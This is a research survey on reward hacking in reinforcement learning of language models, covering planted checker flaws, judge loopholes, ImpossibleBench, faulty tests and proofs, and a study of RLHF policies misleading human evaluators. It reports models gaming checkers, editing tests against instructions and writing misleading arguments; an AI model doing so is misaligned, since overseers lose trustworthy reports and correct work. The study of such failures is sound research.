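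To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3 with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. For each trigger they measured its frequency before training and its conditional advantage. An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The conditional advantage averages this over outputs that contain the trigger, using rewards from the exact checker. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than others. These four triggers show the pattern:

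| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers were about equally associated with failure, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the phrase, instead of answering. The rarer one died out because the policy learned to solve problems without it. An odds ratio alone is therefore not enough to predict what a planted error does, because the effect depends on the trigger's frequency as well as its association with success.

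### A trigger that works half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When the word made the checker accept an output 80% of the time, regardless of the answer, learning was much slower but there was no complete collapse. Qwen3's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked only 50% of the time, neither policy exploited it, and training was almost normal.

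Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. That can't be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on the exact checker and doesn't change with how often the flawed one accepts the trigger.

The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests a better explanation, though nobody has tested it on these runs. In GRPO and similar methods, a type of output becomes more common only while it earns more than the average output. Suppose every output containing code is wrong. With a trigger that works half the time, such outputs earn 0.5 on average. A new policy that is right 20% of the time earns about 0.2, so outputs with code can become more common at first. But correct answers earn 1 and spread faster. Once the average reward passes 0.5, outputs with code earn less than average and become rarer.

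When code earns 80% of the reward for a correct answer, it can keep spreading until the average reward reaches 0.8. But correct answers still earn more, which fits Qwen3's initial fall and later recovery. At 100%, code earns as much as a correct answer and is easier to produce, so the reward doesn't push the policy back toward arithmetic.

### Why error rates on a fixed set mislead

Training with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3's score by about 3 points, while training with one that made mistakes only on outputs containing "python" lowered it by 85. Ranking these checkers by their average error rate before training would have put them in the wrong order, because few early outputs contained the word.

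Reducing a checker's errors can make the trained policy worse. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo3. The policies probably learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate because the errors were one-sided.

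The same flaw can also be disastrous for one policy and harmless for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw never made the checker wrongly accept an answer, and the model learned normally.

A larger or better-labelled fixed set wouldn't solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limitation in *Reward Bias Substitution*, for attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. Even when the experimenter knows the true quality of every output in a fixed set, two corrected reward models can get identical results on that set and still produce policies of different quality. The experimenter has to examine outputs from the trained policies to tell the two reward models apart.

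### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws are simpler than natural ones. A CHERRL run has one bonus of constant size, whereas a real judge has many overlapping biases. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized long responses during training, a small Llama model wrote shorter ones, but it also sounded more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. An experiment that planted one flaw and tracked only that flaw would miss such a shift.

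Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, came closer to natural conditions by using flaws the judges already had. Seven judges checked a policy's answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers, and some of them accepted meaningless answers such as a single "{" or "Thought process:". Only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, so the experimenters first fine-tuned the policy on data that included the patterns at chosen rates. They then trained it against one judge at a time.

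They predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = (answers per step) × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts)

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts it less often. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

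A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. No exploitation occurred on easy problems. Most answers to these problems already earned a reward, so a trick that the judge accepted gained little over the average.

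These results suggest that the main lesson from planted flaws applies to natural ones, at least for a small policy that already has the relevant habit. They don't show how often natural flaws lead to exploitation. Planted flaws may exaggerate that risk because experimenters choose features that a policy can produce. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that natural errors in programming tests inflated the training reward without a measurable loss of ability.

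Another objection is that CHERRL's clean judge has its own biases. These cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap would not reveal a policy that had learned to mislead the clean judge too, as happened to the gold judge in the Meta and Yale experiment. Two of the experimenters graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is about as large as the gaps used to date the onset, and an average over all the sampled steps doesn't show whether the judge's errors grew during training. The drops in IFBench scores are better evidence that quality declined, because IFBench, like IFEval, grades outputs with programs instead of a judge.

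## Tasks with checkable answers

Programs can also supply the gold standard for a whole training run when they can check the answers to the tasks, as in mathematics, logic and programming. The reward comes from one check, such as a judge or a few unit tests, and the measurement comes from a stricter one, such as an answer key, a much larger set of tests or a formal proof. Egashira and colleagues used this design with errors they had planted, but it also works with the errors that judges and checkers already make.

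### Setting up the comparison

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find tasks with both a cheap check and a stricter one, and set some of the tasks aside for testing.
2. Train the policy with the cheap check as its reward, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Run both checks on the same outputs from each checkpoint. Each check gives a share of outputs accepted, so the experimenter can subtract one from the other without the rescaling that reward models need.
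4. Train a second policy from the same starting model with the stricter check as its reward. If a gap appears only in the first run, the cheap check is the likely cause.

Like any gold standard, the stricter check must stay out of the first run's reward. The experimenter also shouldn't use it to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to keep, because picking the best of many scores is a mild form of optimization.

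The policy must also be unable to read the hidden tests or answers. This is easy to ensure for a model that only writes text, but harder for an agent that can run commands and search for files. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. To solve an issue, a model has to write a patch that passes the project's tests.

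### Rewards that drifted from the truth

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) follows this design closely, using a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle describes some trains and asks for a rule that explains which of them go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weaker checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every train gets the right label. A policy can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule that explains why they go east. The stricter checker renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule, which makes a list of names fail without affecting a real rule.

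Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps with each checker. The maximum reward was 10. When the weaker checker gave the reward, both scores rose together until about step 250. The weaker checker's score then kept climbing while the stricter checker's levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart. When the stricter checker gave the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

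The two runs differed only in the reward, which is good evidence that the weaker checker caused the gap, although there was only one run of each kind. The stricter checker's score stopped rising but didn't fall, so this was a plateau rather than overoptimization. Even with the renaming, the stricter checker can accept a rule that fits only the trains in its own puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to finished models. GPT-5-nano's answer passed only the weaker check on 368 of them, compared with 4 for GPT-5 and none for GPT-4o. They conclude that such answers are specific to models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the training runs are, because two of the three Olmo models with that kind of training never gave such an answer, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI had trained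 its models.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked a mathematics reward that combined two checks. An answer-matching program first compared the policy's final answer with an answer key, and a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters then rechecked any answer the program had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems with the key, but its verdicts were never used in the reward.

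With an off-the-shelf judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to recognize more of the correct answers. On a fixed set of answers that the matcher had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the fine-tuned judge did worse in training. At about step 450, the reward suddenly diverged from GPT-4o's score, which fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the judge accepted.

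The policy's best average on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge, 57.3% with the off-the-shelf judge and 55.0% with the matcher alone. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect the later collapse.

GPT-4o is also a judge, but comparing an answer with a key is much easier than grading an essay. On 1,000 answers, its verdicts had a kappa of 0.93 with those of human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But none of those answers came from a policy that had learned to exploit a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of meaningless answers. If GPT-4o also accepted some of this policy's meaningless answers, the real decline was steeper than the measured one.

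Another judge, with 3 billion parameters, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. They recommend this kind of judge, but leaving out the reasoning isn't a general safeguard, because policies in the Meta and Yale experiment exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Those judges assessed open-ended responses without an answer key, which probably made them easier to exploit.

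### A lenient reward that did little harm

Zhang got a different result with weak unit tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In five runs the reward came from the benchmark's own tests, about three per task, and in five others it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang chose the main analysis before seeing any results.

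On the training tasks, the policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained with the larger test sets. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test set. The policies trained with the larger sets scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups had improved on the starting model, by two to three points on the new MBPP tasks.

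The 8.37 points aren't a proxy-gold gap as defined earlier, because they come from comparing two groups of policies under two different sets of tests. They are probably mostly due to the original tests being lenient from the start, and a constant amount of leniency raises the reward but is little evidence of what the policy has learned. Among the programs that passed the original tests during training, the share that failed the larger set hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. This share did not grow in two other small models, even over 800 steps. Most of the same wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the models before training.

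The reward drifted in the first two experiments but not in this one, probably because a list of names or a meaningless answer can work on many problems, while a weak set of tests accepts particular wrong programs for one task, and a policy can't easily reuse those programs on other tasks. There was still some pressure in the wrong direction. In about 12% of the answer groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger test set, so the reward favored only programs that failed the larger set. Larger policies or longer tasks might turn that pressure into more general behavior, and Zhang makes no claim beyond small models and short runs.

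### Tests that no correct program can pass

Experimenters don't need a second check for every output if they make the task impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected result, for example by requiring a function to return 5 when the instructions imply 4. The other keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input.

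On these tasks, a program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is wrong. The approval rate therefore equals the share of outputs wrongly accepted, and wrong rejections can't offset wrong acceptances in this figure.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the project's own fix and on the unchanged code, and kept the task only if both failed. This check removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed result and 3.4% of those with a contradictory pair. LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, had no standard solutions to run, so a few of its altered tasks may still be solvable.

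The instructions told the models to put the specification first, to stop if they found a faulty test, and not to edit the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with a contradictory pair. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests anyway, and others got around them without editing them.

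The wording of the instructions made a very large difference. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, letting the model report a faulty task and stop reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Part of the high rate under loose instructions may therefore come from a model guessing that the user cares most about passing the tests. Such a guess explains less of the 54% rate, because GPT-5 had clear instructions to the contrary.

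These percentages also don't measure how many of a model's ordinary passes are false, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less need to work around it. Zhong and colleagues did not test models before and after training. Running the same tasks on successive checkpoints would show whether training makes false passes more common.

Hiding the tests from the models reduced false passes to almost zero but somewhat lowered the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Hiding the test files isn't enough during training, because a policy rewarded by hidden tests can learn what passes over many attempts without reading the tests.

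### Answer matchers

Every design that uses a real checker depends on how often the checker is wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer matchers by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error, so nobody has to judge the cases one by one. The four configurations differed widely:

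| Answer matcher | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Three-stage comparison (as text, as numbers, then as algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify with its default settings | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify reading only plain expressions | 53.8% |

With the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used software library, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. The three-stage comparison never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. It also allowed a small relative error, so it accepted every wrong answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

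Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it was supposed to handle, so the four percentages don't cover exactly the same rewrites. They also aren't error rates on real outputs, since models don't write every variant equally often. Huang and colleagues measured three matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on a harder set of problems. They also rejected correct answers from stronger models more often than those from weaker ones.

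*TinyV* (2025) attributes most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, and finds that these rejections slow training. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This figure is much higher than 14% partly because it is a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones.

### Unit tests

Unit tests often pass wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program should do. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three attempts at the whole set. (Gupta and Joshi report 28.5%, from an earlier version of the paper.) The success rate therefore depends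 on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

A patch that passes may be right, even if the model was trying to write a wrong one. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the project's own fix, ran both on the same inputs, and counted only patches that behaved differently from the fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any part of the project's fix, 31% of its passing patches were the same as that fix.

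Two patches can behave differently without either being wrong, because the issue may not specify every behaviour. Counting only tasks where the two patches differ on an input that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

These results come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary patches pass by mistake. To study that, Rajan examined 873 patches from the data behind an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed those patches and judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. No person checked its verdicts, and two other model reviewers only partly agreed with it.

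Tests for large software projects can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some of that benchmark's tests require details that the task description leaves out, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular code change, not every valid solution.

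Adding tests can reduce the number of wrong programs accepted but increase the number of correct ones rejected. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests also failed on the correct fix. Zhang found a similar problem with the larger test sets. Of the 2,821 programs from the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets, only about 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, inputs that the task didn't allow, or limits on running time.

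### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean avoids both kinds of error in a narrow sense. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement beyond reasonable doubt. But Lean can't check whether that statement faithfully translates the original problem.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five collections of Lean problems for such faults. Some translations leave out part of the problem, so a model can earn full credit for proving something easier. One had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Other faults make a correct problem impossible to prove. For example, if a problem concerns positive integers and the translation uses Lean's natural numbers, the statement also has to hold for 0, where it may be false. Lean's arithmetic causes subtler errors, because subtracting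 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero.

Their automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings and could prove that the statement was faulty for 398 of them. The warnings can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include false alarms and cover 13 overlapping versions of the five collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faults can raise a model's score by making statements easier or lower it by making them impossible.

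The checking software can also have bugs. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers reported had passed only because of a bug in Lean, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Training strongly rewards a policy for finding such bugs, so trusting formal proofs also requires up-to-date software and strict rules about what a proof may use.

### Why the direction of the error matters

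Suppose a training judge accepts 80% of a policy's answers, and 70% are really correct. The true gap is 10 points, but an imperfect gold standard will measure a different one:

| Gold standard | Answers it accepts | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| Rejects 14% of correct answers | 60.2% | 19.8 points |
| Accepts 14% of wrong answers | 74.2% | 5.8 points |

A strict answer matcher therefore exaggerates how much the judge overrates the policy, and a weak set of tests understates it. If one check errs only by rejecting correct answers and the other only by accepting wrong ones, an experimenter can use both to bound the true gap, which lies between the two measured gaps.

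As with gold judges, a change in a matcher's error rate during training can look like a trend in the gap, and matchers do wrongly reject more answers from stronger models. Suppose the share of correct answers that the matcher rejects rises from 8% to 14% over a training run, while the policy stays 70% correct and the judge keeps accepting 80% of all answers. The gold score then falls from 64.4% to 60.2%, and the measured gap widens by 4.2 points, even though the answers are no worse and the judge is no more lenient.

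When a checker provides the training reward, its wrong rejections mostly waste good answers. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points on their benchmarks by using the off-the-shelf judge to recover some of the good answers the matcher had rejected. Wrong acceptances are different because the policy can learn to exploit them, as happened with the fine-tuned judge. A developer may therefore prefer a strict matcher as the reward but find it a poor gold standard for measuring the gap.

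### Correct code that nobody would merge

Even a perfect checker measures only what its tests or answer key cover. Besides passing tests, a software patch has to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave other features working. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures part of the gap between passing tests and meeting these other requirements. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had already passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes go into their projects, didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

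METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below the test results before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

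The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch by a model as a good patch by a person. This is reasonable but hard to check, and a maintainer may have recognized some of the old human patches. The review also lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run. METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The results therefore don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now well behind the best.

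Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had been wrong to accept them. Others worked but fell short in style or quality. Whether the tests were also wrong to accept those depends on what the experimenter means by true quality.

The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether training on tests makes code less acceptable to maintainers. The gap between test results and merge rates seemed to grow by about 10 points a year from older to newer models, but that estimate is uncertain (standard error 5.5 points). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers.

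Using maintainers' decisions as the gold standard captures more of what makes code useful, but it brings back the reliance on human judgment that checkable answers were meant to avoid. Each merge decision is one person's opinion of a patch, and these maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

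## Human evaluators before and after preference training

In METR's review, the maintainers' judgments were the gold standard. Wen and colleagues instead tested human evaluators against answer keys and unit tests, measuring how often people accepted a policy's outputs and how often their verdicts were wrong, before and after preference training. The study, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is the best-known measurement of the gap with human evaluators. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, takes the study's figures at face value as evidence that human feedback can push a policy toward a persuasive style without making it more accurate.

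Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame much of the effect on bugs such as truncated inputs, and report that they failed to reproduce one of the training results after fixing the bugs. They object to how the experimenters trained the policies, and did not repeat the human evaluations.

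### From exploited scores to misled people

Most earlier experiments had shown policies exploiting a score. Wen and colleagues cite examples in which people could see the problem: the summarizer trained on word overlap, a game-playing boat that circled and hit the same target repeatedly for points, and a chatbot trained on a model of StackExchange upvotes, which wrote longer but worse answers.

Other experimenters produced misleading outputs deliberately. Some fine-tuned a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and others designed rewards to encourage known bad behaviour. The closest earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In the part of that study with human subjects, however, the prompt explicitly told the model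 to deceive them.

Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour of this kind I-Sophistry (the I is for "intended"). They were looking for U-Sophistry, which arises from ordinary training without the developers intending it. Both terms refer to the developers' intentions and do not imply that the policy has a goal of deceiving anyone.

### Two tasks and three rewards

QuALITY contains reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it. An output counted as correct if the chosen option was right, however bad the argument was.

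The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

The policies were small even for 2024. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered the questions, and a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote the programs. The experimenters first fine-tuned them on 531 example answers with arguments and on reference programs for 2,148 problems. The resulting models were the starting policies, which the experimenters then trained with reinforcement learning on one of three rewards:

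- **Task-specific reward model (questions).** It learned from 8,525 human evaluations of answers with arguments, which came from an earlier study that gave its evaluators no time limit.
- **General reward model (questions).** It learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two models' replies.
- **Two easiest tests (programs).** A program earned the reward if it passed the two APPS tests that the starting policy's programs passed most often.

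The third reward, based on two tests, imitates how people evaluate programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how their evaluators worked. On average, the evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The two-test reward later had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

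This makes the reward a realistic substitute for human approval, but it also makes the programming result less surprising. If people judge programs mainly with a few easy tests, a policy that learns to pass easy tests will win their approval. In the question-answering settings, the policy had to find weaknesses that a learned reward model happened to share with people.

### Collecting the verdicts

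Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers, and 20 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge the programs. After everyone had judged ten practice items, the experimenters dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the policy, wrote careless tests or seemed to be submitting a chatbot's opinions. That left 35 evaluators for the answers and 10 for the programs. This screening probably made the evaluators harder to mislead than the original group.

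Evaluators saw each question with its passage, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Reading a whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant parts or rely on the argument. For programs, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The interface stopped them from copying the code, so they couldn't easily ask a chatbot about it.

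Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection and was scored as right only when the output was wrong.

The pay rewarded accuracy, but not honest reports of confidence. A verdict on a question earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 otherwise. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator whose chance of being right is p would earn an average of 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays better whenever p is above one in six, so it was always the best choice for someone who picked the more likely verdict. Wen and colleagues had wanted to discourage "unsure" answers,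 and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

The evaluators didn't know which policy had produced an output. Nobody judged the same question twice, so different people judged the two policies' outputs for each question.

The experimenters sampled 250 questions per dataset. They chose 200 on which the starting and trained policies were either both right or both wrong, balancing the two cases, and 50 on which only one policy was right. They then reweighted the verdicts to match the full set of questions. If only one policy was right on 30% of all questions, the 50 questions would make up 20% of the sample but count for 30% of the result. According to a footnote, the human study had earlier focused on a different set of questions, so the reweighting was apparently not part of the original plan.

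### More approval and more errors

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed:

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
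| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the rise in errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The study's abstract reports that false positive rates increased by 24.1% and 18.3%. These figures, from the first and last columns, are percentage-point increases. The first is a relative increase of 59%.

The evaluators had the passage, an argument and three minutes, yet their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The ordinary margin of error for 250 answers is about six points, and the reweighting makes it somewhat wider, so the true rate could be close to 50%, which would still mean the evaluators did no better than chance.

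For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The two identities from the opening section then show which errors became more common. Approval minus correctness grew by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points and the error rate by 7.4, so as shares of all outputs:

change in wrongly accepted = (7.4 + 11.2) / 2 = +9.3 points

change in wrongly rejected = (7.4 − 11.2) / 2 = −1.9 points

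Evaluators accepted almost exactly as many correct answers as before, so practically the whole rise in approval consists of wrong answers.

In the other two settings, the calculation is approximate because it has to assume that correctness stayed the same. For programs, wrong acceptances rose by an estimated 14 points and wrong rejections didn't change. With the task-specific reward model, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5. That setting had the smallest rise in approval but the largest rise in errors, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the approval rate. Greater leniency alone can't explain the rise in wrong rejections, since more lenient evaluators would have rejected fewer correct answers.

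### The same wrong answer with a different argument

The false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong. This makes the comparison especially close for QuALITY, where each question has only two options, so both policies must have chosen the same wrong one. Evaluators therefore saw the same question, passage and answer in both conditions, and only the argument differed. In the experiment with the general reward model, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time when they read the starting policy's argument and 70.2% of the time when they read the trained policy's.

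Programs can't be compared as closely, because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways. The trained policy had learned to pass easy tests, so its remaining mistakes may simply have been harder to notice.

Although there were 250 questions, these rates are based on only about 100 outputs from each policy, because both policies were wrong on about half of the 200 matched questions. The starting policy was the same in both question-answering settings, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. This is probably because the two trained policies got different questions wrong, so the starting policy's rate was based on different questions. The increases of about 24 points are much larger than this difference.

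After the model's preference training, evaluators also accepted wrong answers to questions with 100% confidence more often. For incorrect programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Checks on the evaluators

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates on the two policies' outputs to check whether a few gullible people had produced the rise in errors. They found that most people did worse on the outputs produced after preference training. They then used a paired t-test on the changes in each person's error rate to estimate how likely so large an average change would be if training had no effect. For programs, the error rate rose for nine of the ten students, but the result only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05 because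 ten people is a small sample for such a test.

Each person's error rate on questions is very noisy. If only one person judged each output, 35 people shared 500 outputs in each setting, so each judged about seven per policy. The test accounts for this noise and shows that the increase was probably not limited to these evaluators. It can't show whether another training run with the same reward would have produced an equally misleading policy.

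Evaluators don't seem to have made less effort with the trained policy's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. The evidence for questions is weaker because evaluators used the full three minutes allowed for both policies, so a difference in effort wouldn't show up in the times.

### Training on correctness instead

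As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with the gold standard as the reward. The question-answering policy earned a reward only for the right option, and the programming policy only for passing every test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the outputs became misleading because of flaws in the proxies, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

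The control is more convincing for programs, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better. For questions, the reward didn't encourage good arguments, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as rejecting the answer. The low false positive rate therefore comes partly from bad arguments and doesn't show that evaluators had become better at judging the answers.

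Rewarding only correctness can make outputs harder to evaluate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solved a problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right from wrong before training, but became slower and less accurate as training continued, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

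People can therefore misjudge outputs either because the outputs are hard to follow or because wrong ones look right. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish these causes. The false positive rate helps distinguish them, which is why the results of Wen and colleagues are more informative than a drop in accuracy alone would be.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained small models, called verifiers, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and trained the larger model in two roles. It was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly in the "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly in the "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, until they judged them as well as solutions from before training. However, the model solved fewer problems than when it was trained for correctness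 alone.

The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that the experimenters describe as potentially flawed. It supports the claim, which Wen and colleagues also rely on, that wrong outputs that fool the evaluator used in training can also fool people who played no part in it.

### How the outputs changed

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out what had misled them. In question answering, the starting policy's errors were often easy to spot. In one case, it argued at length for option A and then for option B, and the evaluator wrote that it was unclear which one the argument supported. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more often internally consistent.

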